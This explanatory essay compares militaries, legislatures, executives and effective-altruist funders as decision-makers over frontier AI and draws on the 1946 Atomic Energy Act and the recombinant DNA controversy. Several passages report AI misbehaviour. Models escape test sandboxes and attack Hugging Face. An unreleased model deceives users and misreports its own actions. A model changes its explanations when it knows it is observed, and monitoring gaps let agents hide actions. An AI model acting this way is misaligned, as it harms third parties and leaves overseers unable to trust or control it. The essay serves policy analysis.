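# Who should decide about advanced AI: militaries, legislatures, executives or effective-altruist funders

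## What has to be decided about advanced AI, and how can a decision-maker be judged?

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and their expected successors. A general-purpose system can draft a contract, repair a computer program and help with a chemistry problem, whereas most older AI programs did a single job, such as reading X-rays. A few companies, called frontier developers, train these systems, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They first have a model learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and other data, which is called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The companies then sell access to the model, increasingly as an agent, a program that pursues a goal on a computer through many steps with little supervision.

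The newest of these models have abilities that would concern any government. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating. With suitable tools, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding the individual steps. In OpenAI's tests, Astra built an attack on a hardened web browser that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

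Defence ministries, elected legislatures, national executives, and effective-altruist funders and the researchers they pay all have or want a say over advanced AI. When none of them decides, which is most of the time, the companies building it do. It helps to separate the decisions before comparing these actors, since an actor suited to one decision may be a poor choice for another.

### Five kinds of decision

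Training a system and releasing it are separate decisions, although public debate often treats them as one. A company can do harm with a model it never sells, because its staff use the model and its tests can go wrong. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards have to cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. Staff at the companies seem to make the same distinction. According to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, some researchers believe their companies may have to restrict access to the most advanced models, while others question whether to keep training more capable ones before better safety methods exist.

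In November 2026, Anthropic made a decision about training alone when it delayed the pretraining of its latest model until January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Decisions about release can be partial. OpenAI planned to offer Astra widely but to let only a small group of testers use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first.

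One decision is how the state may use AI in war and surveillance. Here the state is a customer, and law, contract and the seller's own rules can all affect what it does. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over this decision because Anthropic wanted a veto over the use of its models for fully autonomous lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon's view was that the buyer decides. In *Gods and demons*, an Open Forum essay, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute considers that view defensible for specific military uses under civilian democratic oversight, but doubts it will hold once AI is used throughout security and civil life.

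Somebody also has to decide what level of risk is acceptable. An essay in The Intrinsic Perspective (2026) recalls that the physicist Arthur Compton said he would have stopped the first atomic test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million. The essay adds that almost everyone at the AI laboratories puts the existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk of human extinction) many times higher. The comparison is loose, because those odds are personal judgements and there is no accepted method for calculating them, but it shows that estimating a risk is different from setting a limit on it. Experts can provide the estimate, but their training gives them no special standing to say how much danger other people should bear. OpenAI set such a limit when it concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", since the company itself had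 decided what would count as sufficient.

In an emergency, someone must switch off a model, cut its network connection or warn its victims within hours or days. A legislature cannot draft a statute that fast, so it has to choose beforehand who will act and under what conditions. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California took up the matter in November 2026 with proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for the laboratories.

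### Decision by default

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. By then it had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data-processing software. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agent then gained wider permissions, moved through the internal network and carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

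Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the breach. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had been working through ExploitGym, a test of skill at attacking software. OpenAI published a technical report in late August. The company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

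OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it tightened network controls and monitoring. It resumed smaller work under stricter rules and held back a large reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it to continue without slowing. Both companies may have been right, since they had different models and safeguards. But each decided for itself whether to pause, at a time when it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

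OpenAI paused again in September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time the company stopped training its most capable models, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the company's statement about it to 23 October.

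OpenAI had to decide whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. It had meant to launch the model in October but shelved it in late September because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a system follows human intent. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model showed more deception than its predecessor and sometimes gave false accounts of what it had or had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The decision is evidence in OpenAI's favour, since the company gave up a flagship product shortly before its developer conference. However, OpenAI set the bar itself and had the power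 to lower it.

On 12 June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The government appears to have worried that users could jailbreak Fable 5, that is, talk it past its safety restrictions. Anthropic replied that it had seen no evidence of a broad or universal jailbreak, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

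The Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409 in the same month. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes the resulting framework as "de facto" licensing of AI models and notes that the administration had still not published it as of mid-October, so it was unclear even which models it covers. Companies therefore decide by default, in that their choice stands unless a government steps in. The June directive also dealt only with access to models that Anthropic had already trained.

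### Authority, veto and influence

An actor can affect these decisions through formal authority, veto power or influence. Formal authority is the legal power to make a decision that binds others. Veto power is the ability to stop a decision without being able to make it alone. Influence is anything that changes what the holders of those powers do, including research, advice, money and publicity. Frontier developers also physically possess the models, so if everyone else does nothing, the choice stays with them.

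A defence ministry, such as the Pentagon in the United States, buys AI systems and decides how the armed forces use them. Its authority covers its own operations and contracts. It answers to an elected head of government, directly or through ministers, and depends on a legislature for its budget.

Legislatures make the laws that bind everyone else, and they can question officials and company heads in public. Their members have to win elections. But a bill can be blocked at several points. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* describes these for the United States after the elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. A bill generally needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which the minority can use to block a vote, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes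 in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if united, Senate Democrats would be four votes short of overcoming a filibuster and eleven short of an override. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but he expects an override to be hard, and the president opposes binding AI regulation.

The executive consists of the president or cabinet and the civilian agencies under them. It applies the law and can act in days under powers the legislature has already granted, as the June directive showed. It also employs many of the government's technical staff.

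Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and time can do the most good. Its funders are donors and foundations that came out of the movement or use its methods to give, above all Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. They decide where their own grants go, but otherwise they mostly have influence. They can pay for the study that a senator's adviser reads, but they cannot pass or block a bill. Wiblin's plan is a small example, since he works for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in the same movement, and every step in the plan requires a member of Congress to act.

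### Three standards

Accountability is an actor's duty to explain its decisions to someone who can correct, punish or remove it. An explanation alone is not enough. OpenAI published a long account of why it judged Astra safe, but readers who disagreed could not overrule it. Companies answer to shareholders and courts, but shareholders have narrower interests than the public. Caution and profit need not always conflict, since Anthropic's newly listed shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced its training delay, according to WPXI.

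Expertise is the technical and strategic knowledge an actor can bring to a decision in the time available. It depends on access as well as skilled staff. OpenAI suspected that a public test of Astra's skills had become unreliable because the model's training data might have included the answers, so it built a private version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. An outsider with equally good engineers but no access to the model could not have done the same. Governments more often have the strategic knowledge, such as what a rival state would do with a stolen model.

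Legitimacy can mean the right to decide for others (the normative sense) or people's belief that an actor has that right (the descriptive sense). A government can have one without the other. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy depends on who took part in a decision and whether the people it affects had a voice. Output legitimacy depends on how good the results are for those people.

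Arguments about AI tend to base legitimacy on either the public's say in a decision (input) or its results (output). Wroe, writing in Open Forum, holds that a democratic state has a legitimacy no company can match, because it exists to serve all its people and answers to them, while a company exists to sell products and earn returns. The Intrinsic Perspective goes further and calls for voters and their representatives to take control from the companies at once. Both arguments rest mainly on input. Those who would leave matters to specialists usually argue from output, claiming that people who understand the technology will make fewer mistakes. That argument has a particular weakness here, because results can only vindicate a decision after the event, and the worst outcomes people fear from advanced AI would leave little chance to correct the decision-maker. The input view has a weakness too,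 since a vote in which everyone took part can still produce a disaster.

### The principal-agent problem

Few people with authority over AI make the detailed decisions themselves. Voters elect legislators, legislators pass a general law and leave the details to an agency, and the agency may rely on tests by an outside evaluator or by the company itself. Social scientists call the one who delegates at each step the principal, and the one who acts on the principal's behalf the agent. (An agent here is a person or an organisation, not an AI agent.) The principal delegates because the agent knows more, which also makes it hard for the principal to tell whether the agent has done the work well. When their interests differ, the agent can pass on only convenient facts or take less care when unobserved.

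Interests do differ in this case. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute believes that the companies' views on safety are often sincere, but he points out in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that strict rules might hold back their cheaper competitors, many of them Chinese. A legislator who asks OpenAI about such rules gets informed advice from a company with a stake in the outcome.

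The standard remedies are to monitor the agent, tie its rewards to results, or keep the power to dismiss it. How well monitoring works depends on the monitor's access. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. That is a striking improvement, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and reported the results itself.

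Outside evaluators can do better. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that they had not verified the fixes. METR also studied internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic had invited METR to do this, and companies can usually choose not to invite a monitor.

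Companies also don't fully understand their own models. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests of whether the model could evade oversight, and the model sometimes recognised that it was being observed and changed its explanations. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra still struggles to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Even so, a regulator that relies on a company for information may find that the company doesn't know the answer either.

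### When the standards conflict

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a good test case because most people would probably approve of it. Few others could have matched OpenAI's expertise, since its staff had the model, the test results and an earlier version for comparison. OpenAI also did well on output legitimacy, if one accepts that a model which misreports its own actions should stay off the market. But its accountability was weak, because no outside body had approved the standard and the people who would have borne the risk of a release had no part in the decision.

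If Congress had reserved the decision for itself, voters could have punished its members for a bad one, and input legitimacy would have been far stronger. But the members would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of the tests or wait for someone else's, and the company would have lost sales with every week of delay. A panel of outside evaluators would have understood the evidence better and worked faster, but voters could not have removed them, and critics would soon have asked who had picked them and who paid them.

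Amodei's proposal lies in between. He wants mandatory testing by government agencies, or by third parties they license, and a legal power to block the training or deployment of models whose safety has not kept pace with their abilities. This would put an accountable body in charge and give it technical help. The agency would still need staff who know roughly what the companies know, and many of those people now work for the companies. Hiring them risks regulatory capture, where the agency comes to favor the firms it is supposed to govern, but without them it would depend on the firms' own reports.

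## How was control settled for atomic energy and genetic engineering?

In 1946, after the army, scientists and politicians had argued for most of a year, Congress gave control of atomic energy to a new civilian commission. Similar groups disagreed about genetic engineering in the 1970s, but scientists kept most of the control until a city council stepped in. Writers on AI often draw lessons from the nuclear case in particular, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so.

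### The fight over the atomic bomb

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, so at the end of the war the army controlled the laboratories, factories and weapons. In October 1945 members of Congress introduced the May-Johnson bill, which the army had helped to draft and President Truman at first supported. The bill would have placed all forms of atomic energy under a commission of military and civilian experts (Garisto, 2021, *December 1945*). Breaking its secrecy rules could have led to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

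Scientists were divided over the bill. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, three of the project's leading physicists, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and (with some misgivings) Robert Oppenheimer, found it acceptable. But many of their colleagues at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory and at Oak Ridge in Tennessee had tolerated military control only because of the war. They had no formal say, so they wrote to Congress and went to the newspapers. Time's *THE ATOMIC AGE*, a report from the period, describes a House committee that received so many protests that it began to overhaul the bill. Some scientists even talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a confrontation.

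Senator Arthur Vandenberg used a parliamentary manoeuvre to hold up the army's bill in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support late in 1945. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a new special committee on atomic energy, introduced a substitute that left the military out. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, complained that McMahon's bill had weak security and gave the armed forces too small a role. The Nuclear Museum credits Groves with persuading Vandenberg to propose a military liaison board, which Congress accepted in altered form.

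Truman signed the result on 1 August 1946, about ten months after the first bill and just under a year after Hiroshima.

### The settlement of 1946

The U.S. Congress created a state monopoly through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The new Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. The president appointed the commission's five members with the Senate's consent and could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members could hold no other job. The president also chose nine civilians to advise them on scientific questions.

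The armed forces could delay and contest the commission's decisions but not overrule them. The commission had to consult a Military Liaison Committee on anything that the committee thought related to weapons. If the officers on the committee objected to a decision, they could appeal to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy, and either secretary could refer it to the president, who had the final say.

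Congress also oversaw the commission through a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, with at most five of each nine from the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and all bills on atomic energy went through it. The committee could also summon witnesses and hire its own experts. This was a serious answer to the principal-agent problem, because a standing committee with its own staff can learn enough to question an agency properly. The commission also had to report any new industrial use of atomic energy to Congress and wait ninety days before licensing it, which gave legislators time to forbid it. Congress wrote into the law that the social and economic effects of civilian atomic energy "cannot now be determined" and that the law would have to be revised from time to time.

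The scientists got civilian control of atomic energy but not the openness they wanted. The final Act allowed the death penalty, if the jury recommended it, for passing on atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States. This was far harsher than the penalties in the bill the scientists had fought. Congress also barred exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses until it was satisfied that international safeguards worked.

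Such safeguards were not established. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Secrecy also failed, since Soviet spies had already infiltrated the Manhattan Project.

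### Who could use the bomb

The Act has no provision on the gravest decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. It required the president to approve weapons production at least once a year and let him order the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces. People often cite the Act for that reason as the legal basis for the president's power to launch a nuclear attack, but The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry in an online collection of historical documents, notes that its weapons provisions cover only manufacture and custody, meaning who physically holds the weapons.

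Under Truman, the commission kept almost the whole stockpile because officials feared that the military might use the weapons too soon. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the armed forces held nearly all of the weapons but still needed the president's authorization to use one, either directly or in advance. Time's *THE CONGRESS* reported in 1946 that a Senate committee had spent five months on whether civilians or soldiers should guard the bomb. Congress then passed no rule on who could order its use. The president had that authority, and neither the commission nor the joint committee had a veto.

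### The commission's two jobs

Congress had also asked the commission both to promote atomic energy and to set its safety standards, two duties that could conflict. The problem got worse in 1954, when Congress opened the field to private companies, because the commission now had to encourage and police an industry. In 1974 Congress broke up the commission and, as Legal Authority's *Atomic Energy Act* records, divided its functions between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Research and Development Administration. This put the officials who licensed reactors in a different agency from those who promoted them.

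The joint committee no longer exists either. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld note in *Atomic Energy Acts* that separate House and Senate committees now deal with nuclear energy.

### The biologists' moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to combine genes from a virus that causes tumours with other DNA. A colleague, Robert Pollack, warned him that the result might get into *E. coli*, a widely used laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not rule this out, so he stopped. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium that followed. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and worried scientists asked the National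 Academy of Sciences to act. Berg gathered a small group, which published a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974 asking researchers everywhere to halt such work until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all observed the moratorium.

The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. About 150 people attended, mostly scientists, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. They discussed how the research should resume and spent little time on whether it should. The scientists' caution was sincere, but they also wanted to protect their own freedom. *Trust in Science*, an article about gene editing, quotes Berg's later admission that scientists had feared "crippling restrictions on molecular biology" if the public debated the subject.

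The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that paid for most of this research, released its guidelines on 23 June 1976, almost two years after Berg's letter. The guidelines ranked experiments by the precautions they required. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks and showers on the way out. A second scale covered the organisms. At its middle level, EK2, researchers had to use a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

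No statute backed these rules. The NIH could enforce them by withholding grants, which gave it a near-veto over university research, but a company that took no federal money could ignore them.

### Cambridge takes a vote

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists objected, and a local newspaper took up the story, which then reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. He enjoyed fighting with Harvard, and his supporters lived in an industrial district with long experience of dangerous workplaces. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that Vellucci took recombinant DNA, which scientists had treated as a matter of national research policy, and made it a matter of public health, like a factory that might poison the river. Massachusetts cities already had broad powers to stop anything that endangered health.

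After two crowded hearings, on 23 June and 7 July 1976, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by three months and then by another thirty days. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists who wanted a much wider ban, reports in *Current Opinion* (1976) that the moratorium covered only P3 and P4 experiments, but Scheffler says it covered all recombinant DNA work.

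The council also set up a review board. In a City of Cambridge letter of August 1976, the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen its members. He had considered mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because the city's problem had arisen from experts' disagreement about the hazards, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable scientists who had not already made up their minds. So he picked residents, among them a nurse, a structural engineer, a businessman who had once been mayor and an infectious-disease doctor. They could hire scientific consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for reports.

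In January 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead under stricter conditions than the NIH required. Vellucci proposed a complete ban and lost, then joined the other eight councillors in passing an ordinance on 7 February. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the federal guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies. It banned experiments that needed P4 containment, required laboratories to have a community representative on their safety committees, and allowed a new city committee to inspect the laboratories. The city could fine offenders $200 a day or close the premises.

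The process had taken less than eight months. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore complained that the city had forbidden work that the NIH allowed. The council could also do little about research elsewhere. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that one councillor, Barbara Ackermann, defended the decision to permit the work by saying that scientists would otherwise do it "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town.

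### Was it self-regulation?

Congress never regulated private work with recombinant DNA, but Cambridge passed legal controls, and by 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had rules of their own. Many accounts still present Asilomar as a triumph of scientists governing themselves. The National Library of Medicine is wrong about local law when it claims that none of the legal controls proposed at federal, state or local level were enacted.

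The companies wanted some of those rules. When the biotechnology firm Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, an investor warned it about Cambridge's restrictions. But the founders wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and officials in other towns were undecided. By then Cambridge's safety committee was barely active, and the council had accidentally repealed its own ordinance in 1978. Biogen helped negotiate a new one, which passed in 1981 and allowed large-scale production with annual inspections. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no rules. Two hundred residents turned up to question it, the city refused a permit, and after further trouble in Boston the firm settled in Cambridge. Scheffler shows that uncertainty can be worse for a company than a strict rule, though regulation does not always attract business, and some Californian firms looked for lenient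 towns.

The feared epidemics never happened. Berg (1995), writing with a colleague after twenty years and millions of experiments, found no documented hazard to public health from genetic engineering. In hindsight, the scientists who had called the danger slight were right, and some of Cambridge's extra precautions were probably unnecessary. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, believes that Asilomar protected scientists' autonomy for a while but created public distrust in the long run.

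The review board is good evidence that ordinary citizens can learn enough to make a sensible decision about a technical subject. It is weaker evidence of how such a board would cope with a severe danger, because recombinant DNA never posed one that tested the city's safeguards.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

In 1946 the government already owned the bomb factories, and Congress only had to move them from the army to the Atomic Energy Commission. Frontier AI belongs to companies, so the single government AI project that some people now propose would require the state to buy the companies, seize their models or build its own. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, asks readers to imagine that a private corporation had built the atomic bomb and would let Truman have it only with a switch that disarmed it near cities. It concludes that critics of government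 control must explain why anybody else deserves the power.

That demand is fair, but it is harder to answer than the example suggests, because a bomb is a weapon, while the same AI model can help a soldier, a doctor and a schoolchild. Hatz finds that critics of the nuclear analogy often make this point. A monopoly like the one created in 1946 would take ordinary tools away from millions of people to control a few dangerous uses. Even for atomic energy, Congress began to let private industry in after eight years.

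Genetic engineering looks more like AI in this respect, because companies soon did most of the work. But the NIH could discipline the field at first because nearly every laboratory depended on its grants. Frontier AI developers raise their money from investors and customers, so no public funder can discipline them in the same way.

Timing also helped both earlier settlements. The biologists stopped their riskiest experiments while they worked out the rules, which made a delay of almost two years bearable. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks, and rules that took two years to write would arrive after several more models had been released. In 1946, everyone knew from Hiroshima what an atomic bomb could do. Experts still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and a legislature is less likely to act quickly when its advisers disagree.

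AI is also much easier to copy than a bomb. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it has learned. Someone who steals the file can run the model without repeating the training, whereas a country that steals a bomb design still has to produce the plutonium or enriched uranium. Bacteria copy themselves, so the biologists relied on containment and on strains with a one-in-100-million chance of surviving outside the laboratory. AI developers try to contain their models too, but OpenAI's broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and there is no accepted AI equivalent of the weakened strains. Distance also matters less for AI. Cambridge could regulate Harvard's laboratory because an accident there would have started in the city's drains, but a model running in one town can attack a company on another continent.

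Advanced computer chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. Developers need huge numbers of them to train a frontier model, and few companies can make them. Sastry and colleagues, in work that Hatz discusses, argue that governments could therefore control chips much as they control nuclear material. They also point out that chips give off no radiation, which makes a hidden stock harder for inspectors to detect, and that controls on training chips do little once somebody has released a model's weights. Baker, who studied the verification of nuclear treaties, is more hopeful. He thinks inspectors could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early.

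## What is the case for and against letting the military decide?

People who want the armed forces to decide about AI may mean that a defence ministry should decide how its own forces use AI, within the law. Or they may mean that it should control all development of advanced AI, as the US Army controlled the making of the atomic bomb. The first claim is much easier to defend, and arguments for it often do little to support the second.

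### How soldiers use AI

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, defended the first claim in early 2026, when Anthropic wanted to keep limits on military use of its model Claude. He argued that Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations, so a company that adds its own limits is making policy that nobody voted for (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*).

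The armed forces have a clear line of accountability. Soldiers answer through a chain of command to the president, and they can face a court martial if they break the law of war. Commanders also bear the consequences if an AI tool fails or refuses to work during an attack. Michael gave the example of a drone swarm that approaches a base faster than people can react. Officers who have seen the intelligence on such a threat are better placed to plan for it than a company's engineers, most of whom will never see it. Michael still wanted AI to have safeguards, but ones suited to military work.

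His argument is weaker on who wrote the existing limits. He could point to laws on surveillance, but the limits he cited on autonomous weapons were regulations that the Pentagon had issued itself. Rosen notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the main one is internal policy, so officials can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. If limits get their authority from democratic approval, Congress ought to pass some on autonomous weapons.

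### Who develops advanced AI

The broader case for letting the military decide usually starts from national security. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, is a security matter whether or not its developers want it to be. It argues that a rival state could use superintelligence to gain a decisive weapon, terrorists could use it to design a disease, and its makers could lose control of it. The paper calls for governments to track advanced chips and protect model weights from theft.

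Defence ministries and intelligence agencies have long experience of vetting staff, guarding sites and hunting for spies, and they know more than any company about what rival states are building. Their record is imperfect, since Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project while the army was running it. Still, a frontier developer that has to keep its model weights from foreign spies would be foolish to refuse these agencies' help.

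However, the military can help with security without being in control. Much of what Hendrycks and colleagues propose, such as export controls on chips and legal rules for AI agents, is work for civilian agencies and legislatures. Their account of deterrence also gives a reason not to let the military lead. They expect that if one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals will try to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres, fearing that the state might lose control of its AI or might succeed and dominate them. A project run by a defence ministry would look far more like such a bid than a commercial one, even if its managers' only aim was safety.

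A defence ministry also has a narrow purpose, to deter and win wars, and officers have no particular skill in deciding how hospitals or schools should use AI. Secrecy would make mistakes harder to find. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring because the company gave them inside access, and a classified project would probably admit fewer outsiders and publish less of what they found.

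The Pentagon buys its frontier models from private companies. In 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to adapt their systems for military use. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes plans to put commercial models such as xAI's Grok on the Pentagon's classified networks. Rosen cites reports that American forces relied heavily on Claude in the war with Iran even as the Pentagon prepared to drop it. To control development, the Pentagon would have to take over these companies or hire much of their staff. Until then, it would be supervising people who understood the systems better than it did.

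### Two theories of civilian control

Political scientists have long asked how civilians can control an armed force that is stronger than they are and knows more about war. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington proposed a bargain in which civilians set the aims of policy, while officers get wide autonomy over military matters and in return stay out of politics. He called this objective control. He contrasted it with subjective control, in which civilians try to make the military share the outlook of one party, class or institution. He thought this damaged the military's professional judgement.

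Huntington's bargain partly supports letting the military decide how it uses AI. Officers would decide how to fit AI into tactics and training, and politicians would decide which wars to fight. The bargain doesn't support giving the military control over general-purpose AI, because officers earn their autonomy through expertise in using force, which is of little help in deciding how to train a general-purpose model. AI also weakens the case for officers' autonomy within their own field, since software companies now have much of the relevant knowledge.

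The bargain also protects officers from politicians, which matters here because the strongest pressure for speed in the Pentagon has come from a civilian, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, has been more cautious, as one would expect of an officer who fits Huntington's model. He can imagine AI choosing targets, but he told a conference that troops "have to be very careful" about bringing it into the use of lethal force, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

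In *Armed Servants* (2003), Peter Feaver doubted that professionalism was enough. He treated civil-military relations as a principal-agent problem, with civilians as the principal and the military as the agent. The military can "work", by doing what civilians want in the way they want, or "shirk", by following its own preferences. Its choice depends on how far those preferences differ from the civilians', how likely civilians are to notice shirking, and how severely they will punish it. Civilians must decide how closely to monitor the military, because close monitoring takes time and money. Feaver also insisted that civilians have a right to be wrong, so an officer may advise against a bad order but should not quietly thwart it.

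In Feaver's model, the quality of monitoring is decisive for AI, but the model needs more steps of delegation than he gave it. Congress and the president delegate to the defence secretary, the secretary to commanders, and commanders to a contractor's AI model, which may behave in ways the contractor did not expect. A legislator can know that every officer obeyed orders without knowing why the software picked a particular building.

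### The directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but "tanks of this model" is too general to count.

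The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. The Congressional Research Service confirms that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

Most new autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the forces can field the weapon, the same officials decide again, except that the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research. They have to verify, among other things, that

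- the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for new instructions;
- testers have tried it under realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures;
- operators can understand its controls and switch it off;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

Some weapons are exempt from the review, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming missiles or drones. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need" if one of the officials involved requests it. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers this waiver a significant loophole. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Breaking Defense (2023) infers that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or any that did had received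 a waiver. Outsiders could not tell which, so the early record is little evidence of how strict the reviewers would be.

For advanced AI, the directive's scope is a bigger problem than the waiver. It excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, which OpenAI rated "Critical" in Astra. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, so a language model that recommends targets to an officer can fall outside it. Rosen notes that armed forces have already used AI to generate targets in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. The directive's central term is also in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions.

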